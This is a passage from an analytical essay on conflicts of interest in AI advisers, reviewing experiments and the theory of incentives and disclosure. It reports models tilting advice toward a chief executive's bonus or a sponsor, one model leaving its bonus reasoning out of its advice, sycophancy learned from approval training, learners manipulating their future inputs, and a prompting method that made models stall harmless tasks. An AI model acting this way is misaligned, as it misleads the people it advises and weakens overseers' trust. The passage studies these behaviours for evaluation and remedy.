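Some of this increase may be reasonable, since a company can have good reasons to save money when income is disappointing. The effect of reporting to the chief executive is the difference from the auditor's figure, 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points. This difference alone is weak evidence, because one at least as large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time if reporting lines had no effect. The models showed no similar response when deciding on an equipment purchase that could not affect operating income.

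A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. Every model reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The shortfall raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the chief executive would get the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive would. The company's finances were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. The experiment tested only four models, though the difference was in the same direction for all four.

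The main effect appeared in five of the eight models, which cut significantly more when the chief executive's bonus was at stake. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. Because So and Imas chose the models after pilot tests, partly to include some they expected to respond, five out of eight is not an estimate for models in general.

In another follow-up, the documents stated how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research programme. The difference between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor grew to 7.8 points, from which So and Imas conclude that the bias persists when its cost is clear. But most of that difference came from the models reporting to the auditor, which cut 6.9 points less when the forecast fell short, while those reporting to the chief executive cut only 0.9 points more. The difference also falls to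 4.2 points if DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas excluded after seeing its results, is included.

When four models were told that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them, their response to the shortfall fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to identify any conflicts before advising reduced the response by about a quarter, which could easily be chance. Some models openly gave the bonus as a reason for the cut, often without identifying it as a conflict of interest. In one trial, a model worked out in its reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, then left this out of its advice. So and Imas do not treat such omissions as proof of deliberate concealment.

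### A biased adviser in theory

Economists have a precise account of how much a self-interested adviser can communicate. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts. Messages cost nothing and the receiver cannot verify them. The fact is a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the receiver takes action a, the payoffs are

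receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)².

The receiver does best when the action matches the fact exactly, while the sender wants an action higher by b, the sender's bias. For example, a broker might know how much a client should invest but want the client to invest slightly more.

Exact honesty cannot last between two strategic players. If the client believed every figure, the broker would add b to the true one. A client who expected this would subtract b, and the broker would then add more. The broker can still communicate credibly by naming only a range. If the client responds to each range by choosing its midpoint, then a broker whose fact lies on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between their midpoints. This requires each range to be 4b longer than the one below it.

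With b = 0.12, there can be at most two ranges, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The broker says "low" if the right figure is below 0.26 and "high" otherwise, and the client invests 0.13 or 0.63 respectively. If the right figure is exactly 0.26, the broker would like the client to invest 0.38, halfway between those two amounts. If b is 0.25 or more, no informative message is credible.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned this theory into a test for language models. They gave eight models the role of the sender, told them the fact, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. They measured how much each set of messages revealed on a scale from 0, for nothing, to 1, for everything. The averages below leave out Llama 3.3, which too often broke the required format:

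| Bias b | Most ranges possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than a strategic sender, who would name only a range. They typically reported the true figure plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12 they reported 0.50 as 0.62. Instructions to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. People in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than the theory predicts.

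These messages are informative but exaggerated. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the fact, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. A novice who takes 0.62 at face value does what the sender wants and loses 0.12² ≈ 0.014. That is still less than the average loss of about 0.035 that the receiver would suffer from a perfectly strategic sender's two ranges. With this kind of adviser, it is very useful to know how large the stake is as well as that it exists.

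The models' openness does not show that they cannot be strategic. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20–99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. So a developer could not count on a reasoning model to stay as open if its prompt or training taught it to plan its messages.

### Why the results differ between tasks

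A model can look compromised in one of these experiments and open in another. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of Maier and colleagues' trials, but as the sender it revealed more than the theory predicts. The tasks differ in how strongly the prompt encourages favouritism. The flight prompts suggested favouring the sponsor, whereas the models in the chief executive experiment were told of a bonus but not asked to protect it, and their average response was much smaller.

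Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, varied how strongly a model was asked to favor a sponsor within one task. The model asked a simulated shopper a question about their preferences, and a separate system that did not know who the sponsor was then recommended one of two products. With a neutral prompt, the shopper received the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when the model was told that the platform would benefit from the sale but that the model should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the model was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. The test had only 40 cases, all built on one template, but it shows that telling a model about a commercial interest need not change its behavior if it isn't instructed to serve that interest.

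The kind of answer matters too. In the flight task the model had to choose one option, so any favouritism cost the user the full difference in price. In the sender's task it could satisfy the prompt by adding a small amount to a number, which left almost all the information intact. The models could also identify which action would earn the sender the most, so the number may have been a recommendation of that action rather than a statement of fact.

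### Why a prompt reveals little about training

The commission and the sender's payoff were only described in prompts, and the models never received either. How the models responded to these descriptions depended on their earlier training. Developers train models to follow system prompts, which is probably enough to explain why many recommended the sponsored flight and why the size of the commission had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that favours a sponsor when its prompt suggests doing so may have no commercial bias under a neutral prompt.

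These experiments could also miss a commercial bias that training had instilled. Suppose training had taught a model to recommend one airline 30 percentage points too often, whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so that airline would have been the sponsor in some trials and the rival in others, and its advantage would have roughly cancelled out. Choosing sponsors at random is a good way to measure the effect of a prompt, but it hides this kind of bias. Comparing the same model's answers with and without a sponsorship prompt would hide it too, because the bias would affect both sets of answers.

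Models may also recognise that a stake stated in a prompt is a test. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues used further training, rather than prompts, to change models' beliefs about graders. El and Zou came closer to giving models a commercial incentive by training small models to win sales. A more direct experiment would reward one copy of a model for commissions and another for users' later satisfaction with what they bought, then ask both for recommendations under the same neutral prompt.

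The prompt experiments are much better evidence of how models behave in deployment. A business can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and users usually cannot see it. Even a model with no bias from training may recommend the more expensive flight if a travel company's system prompt lists the airlines that pay the company.

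## Who can carry out the check, and what can they do with the result?

Users know even less about a model's training than about its system prompt. To draw a causal influence diagram of that training, an analyst needs information that mostly belongs to the developer:

| What the analyst needs to know | Likely mistake without it | Who probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals training rewarded, and how heavily | Misjudging whether honesty or agreement scores higher | The developer |
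| Who or what graded the answers, and what they could see | Leaving out an arrow from the user's opinion to the rating | The developer and the firms that supply graders |
| What the model observes when it answers | Assuming that the model cannot infer the user's opinion | The developer and the company that deploys the model |
| What the answers affect, including users' later beliefs | Leaving out a path through the user | Nobody completely |
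| How the developer chose between versions of the model | Missing a reward that operates outside training | The developer |

Developers have published some of the information on this list. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named the new reward signal but not its weight. OpenAI published that account only after it had withdrawn the model, so it didn't help people who had already relied on the model's advice.

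An outside evaluator who can only question a finished model can change the user's stated opinion and see whether the answer changes, but can't tell from this which reward produced the behaviour. A regulator who wanted to draw the diagram would need the list of training signals, the graders' instructions and a sample of graded answers. The sample would be especially useful, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimated how strongly people preferred agreement from public collections of human choices alone.

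### An arrow left out of the diagram

A developer with complete records can still draw the wrong diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must know the causal relationships. A developer cannot tell from a system's design how its answers affect people.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a common omission of this kind. Suppose a system predicts which news articles people will click on, and its score is the accuracy of its predictions. Developers often assume that the system's earlier choices have no effect on who visits next. A diagram based on this assumption has no path from the predictions through the users to the score, so it rules out any incentive to change the users. But inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. If the remaining readers are easier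 to predict, accuracy rises. The correct diagram includes the path

articles shown → who visits later → later clicks → later accuracy.

With this path in place, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user population.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning systems would exploit such a path. In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. However, if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. The expected squared errors per step are then

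predicting zero for both: 1 + 1 = 2

always predicting just over 0.5 for one: 1.25 + 0 = 1.25.

A system that considers only the current step should predict zero, because the benefit of the worse prediction comes later. Systems given ordinary training did predict zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a system together and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the worse prediction. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, but the added selection step favoured copies that had made their own future easier.

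Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learning algorithm would find that behaviour with enough capacity and training. Everitt and colleagues' graphical tests concern whether an incentive is present, so an analyst also needs to know about the algorithm to judge whether the incentive would be revealed.

Another test shows how easily an algorithm can reveal an incentive. An agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. The researchers set a standard algorithm, Q-learning, to value only immediate reward, which should have made the agent defect. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Its current move was usually the same as its last one, so the algorithm credited the current cooperation with points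 that the earlier cooperation had earned.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated. The researchers had programmed articles to affect users in these ways, so the results are not evidence about real readers. But they do show that changing the learning algorithm can increase such effects even when the objective stays the same.

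Developers of AI advisers also choose between versions. OpenAI judged the GPT-4o update partly by how trial users reacted. If a developer keeps whichever version brings back the most users, it may choose one that makes people dependent or drives away those who notice errors. This could happen even if the graders in training rewarded only accuracy, and a diagram of the training alone would not show it.

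An analyst checking for instrumental control incentives can include every arrow that might exist, to avoid missing any. The test checks for a directed path, and removing arrows never creates one. So if the test finds no incentive in the fuller graph, it will also find none in any graph made by removing arrows from it. The extra arrows may cause false alarms, however.

This precaution does not work for response incentives. When a grader rewards only accuracy, the user's opinion can have a response incentive if the model has only partial evidence about whether the plan is sound, but not if the model knows. An analyst who wrongly adds an arrow from the truth to the model's decision would therefore miss a possible incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) suggests repeating the analysis on several possible graphs when the structure is uncertain.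 If the result depends on whether graders can see users' opinions, for example, the analyst knows to ask the developer whether they can.

### Software and diagrams drawn by models

PyCID, a free Python library, lets researchers build causal influence diagrams and does much of the calculation needed to analyse them. Everitt and colleagues note that these diagrams do not easily represent causal relationships that change over time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends them to recurring decisions and to agents with limited memory, with software called scikit-agent. The framework so far covers only one agent, so it cannot yet represent an adviser and a user who adapt to each other.

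Language models can also draw the diagrams. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models use PyCID to draw a diagram of a task before starting it. The researchers then added a written version of the diagram to the prompt and let the model revise it while working. On a test of harmful computer code, GPT-4o refused 47% of cases with this method and 31% with an ordinary safety prompt. Some models also completed fewer harmless phone tasks with this method because they stopped to ask permission before reading messages.

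The software checked each diagram for loops, disconnected parts and similar faults, but these checks cannot establish whether the arrows are correct. An arrow from a user's opinion to a rating can pass them even if no grader ever saw the opinion. The diagrams also described the task at hand, with helpfulness and safety as the goals, rather than the training that had shaped the model. A user could ask a model to diagram its own training, but the model may have little information about it, and any bias from that training could affect the diagram.

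### Whether judging incentives takes expertise

Even if a developer published everything on the analyst's list, users would still have to judge how much the incentives mattered. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices cannot do this reliably even for human experts. Critics of climate science point out that scientists want prestige and that many depend on grants for their salaries. Defenders reply that anyone who overturned the consensus would be richly rewarded. Levy accepts the reply but thinks it cannot settle the matter for a novice, because overturning the consensus would take years of work by many laboratories, and financial and social pressure could stop such work from starting.

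Levy does not think climate scientists and paid sceptics are equally compromised, but he claims that it takes knowledge of the field to see why they are not. The tobacco industry, for instance, paid for research that drew attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Someone who looked only for false findings might have seen nothing wrong with it.

According to Levy, people use Goldman's tests to extend trust they already have. They learn which funding is suspect from sources they already trust, for example established universities and newspapers. People who trust different sources may therefore apply the tests conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions.

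In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero says it is very common for an expert to know much more than the listener and to have different interests. He thinks disclosing those interests is perhaps necessary but far from sufficient, and often little help because every available expert has a stake. Car owners, for example, already know that mechanics earn money from repairs. They have reason to be cautious, but they still don't know whether the brakes need replacing.

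Levy's objection is weaker for AI models in two respects. The incentives of a scientific field develop over decades and nobody designs them as a whole, but a developer chooses a model's training set-up and could document it. Reading that documentation also takes much the same skill whether users ask about vaccines or pensions, so a few analysts could serve many people.

But nobody writes down the whole objective. A reward model learns from many human judgments, so Shapira and colleagues had to test such models to find out how often they gave a higher score to endorsing a user's mistake. A diagram also doesn't show how often an incentive to agree leads to wrong answers about vaccines, so someone who knows about vaccines has to check the answers.

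Most users would have to rely on the analysts, so they would again need to trust someone, with some reason to think that the analysts were competent and independent of the developer. Levy recommends improving the institutions that signal who is reliable. He compares them to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer depend on a seller's personal reputation. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work for Google, a developer of AI systems, reach a similar view about AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They propose that trust should rest on properties others can verify, supported by technical standards and institutions.

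Guerrero proposes a public database of experts that would record their credentials, past successes and any history of misleading statements. Courts and journalists could then draw experts from it at random, so nobody could pick the most convenient one. Random selection would also suit audits of AI training, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The pool would have to include people who do not depend on AI companies for work, or random selection would make little difference.

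### When rival models share a bias

Goldman's rule about interests depends on a contrast between two experts. A user who consults models from two competing companies may not get that contrast, because both companies may have trained their models on people's approval. Nearly all the models that Parikh tested agreed with the user more often once the user had stated a preference.

The effect on the value of a second opinion can be large. Suppose each of two models approves 90% of sound plans and 40% of unsound ones, and the user begins by thinking a plan as likely to be sound as not. After one approval, the probability that it is sound is

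0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

If the models make their errors independently, a second approval raises this to

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.16) ≈ 0.84.

If both models approve exactly the same plans, perhaps because both detect that the user likes those plans, the second approval adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.69. Guerrero similarly argues that agreement among human experts is evidence that self-interest has not produced their view only if they do not all have the same incentives.

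Models from rival companies may have the same incentives, since the companies may be competing for the same users' approval. A model whose graders never saw users' opinions would be a better comparison, but users would have to know which model that was.

Users can run a rough test without any documents. They can describe a plan as their own in one conversation, then start a new conversation, describe the same plan as someone else's, and say they doubt it. If the verdict changes, it depended on their apparent opinion. People can seldom do this with a human adviser, who will remember them. The test may fail if the model keeps a memory of earlier conversations. A changed verdict also doesn't prove flattery.

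### What disclosure did in experiments

Nearly all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure is meant to make people discount advice from someone with a conflict, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can leave the people being advised worse off.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes in detail the experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed its value. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the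 estimator guessed too high. A note under the advice either disclosed this conflict or did not mention it.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
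| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators who knew of the conflict departed further from the advice, but only by about $2.50, which could be chance. Their errors grew significantly. The changes in earnings were slightly too small to be statistically significant.

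Individual guesses after disclosure were more scattered and typically further from the right answer. They still averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to pull the average up towards the truth.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. In strategic exaggeration, advisers expect people to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

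A follow-up with 261 people addressed some weaknesses of the coin experiment. Advisers and estimators stayed in the same pairs while they valued four real houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had detailed information about each house, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand so that nobody would overlook it. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings.

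Part of the difficulty is that people cannot easily ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students about quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

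*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several other experiments with results more favourable to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that advice was less biased when clients received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that disclosure helped when clients could punish bad advisers. Sah argues that in medicine, disclosure reminds professionals to put patients first.

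Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. In Koch and Schmidt's study, for example, advisers knew a narrow range containing the true value, and feedback often exposed those who went outside it. But a doctor who overprescribes opioids may sincerely believe that the patient needs them, and the patient may never find out otherwise. The objection is strong, though Cain helped design the original experiments and so has a stake in defending them. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, in a market where advisers had reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

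Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Cain and Banker cite experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt pressure to comply, partly because refusing might look like distrust. The pressure weakened when they could refuse without the adviser knowing.

### Telling users what training rewarded

Not all of these problems carry over to AI, because some depend on the adviser and others on the listener. Users can ignore a model's advice in private, which probably reduces the pressure to comply. Once trained, a model also cannot exaggerate in response to a notice on the developer's website unless the notice appears in its prompt. Listeners still seem likely to discount the advice too little, since a suggested number can influence people whatever its source.

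Exaggeration could still return through later training. In the earlier example of an overconfident adviser, a plain answer convinced 50% of users and an overconfident one 90%. Suppose a warning now makes users more sceptical and the developer trains the next version on their reactions. The result depends on which answers lose more credibility:

| Effect of the warning | Plain answer scores | Overconfident answer scores | Advantage of overconfidence |
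|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Both kinds of answer convince half as many users | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Plain answers convince 20% and overconfident ones 80% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

In the last case, users dismiss answers that sound hesitant, so the warning strengthens the incentive it was meant to counter. This would have the same effect as strategic exaggeration, even if the model didn't know about the warning.

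A useful notice would include advice to give the model's agreement with the user less weight than its disagreement. A notice that reads only "We trained this model partly on user ratings" leaves users to work this out themselves. Users can easily apply the advice because they know their own opinions. Adding how often the model endorses a mistaken view would make the notice more useful, since that rate determines how much less weight agreement should get. An experiment could give people the same AI advice with no notice, a general notice or a notice with these figures, and compare how accurate their final decisions were.

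### Remedies that change the diagram

Institutions have other remedies for human conflicts of interest, and most have some counterpart for models:

| Remedy | Human example | Counterpart for a model | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A doctor tells patients about consulting fees | The developer publishes the training signals | The arrows in the diagram of training stay as they were |
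| Recusal | A committee member with shares in a company does not vote on its drug | Another system answers questions in which the company has a stake | The other system may have the same bias |
| Removing the interest | An accounting firm stops selling consulting services to companies it audits | The developer deletes an arrow or path that rewards the bias, then retrains the model | Habits from earlier training may survive |
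| Independent review | An expert with no stake checks the advice | An evaluator kept out of training tests the answers | The evaluator may make the same mistakes |

Removing the interest has the clearest counterpart. Developers can use graders who do not know users' opinions, or a path-specific objective that gives no credit for changing users' beliefs. Krueger and colleagues tried another method, context swapping, which moves learning systems between copies of an environment. If one system makes its environment easier to predict, the next system placed there gets the benefit. Rotating auditors between clients works in a similar way, because an auditor who goes easy on a client will have moved on before the client can return the favour. Context swapping greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service. Developers therefore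 need to test it, like the other remedies, in the setting where they plan to use it.

Recusal is easiest when the interest comes from a system prompt. A travel company could send questions about airline choice to a model with no instructions about sponsors. If the bias came from training on approval, most available replacements might share it.

Institutions can also give experts a stake in being right. Guerrero describes Chinese airline officials who were responsible for protecting their computers against the millennium bug and had to be in the air as the year 2000 began. A finished model has nothing comparable to lose, but its developer does, so making developers pay for harmful advice would give them a reason to choose better training objectives. Users could benefit without understanding those objectives. Guerrero says that such arrangements generally require outsiders to be able to observe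 whether the expert succeeded. A court may find it much harder to establish that a model's flattery led someone to make a bad investment than that a plane landed safely.
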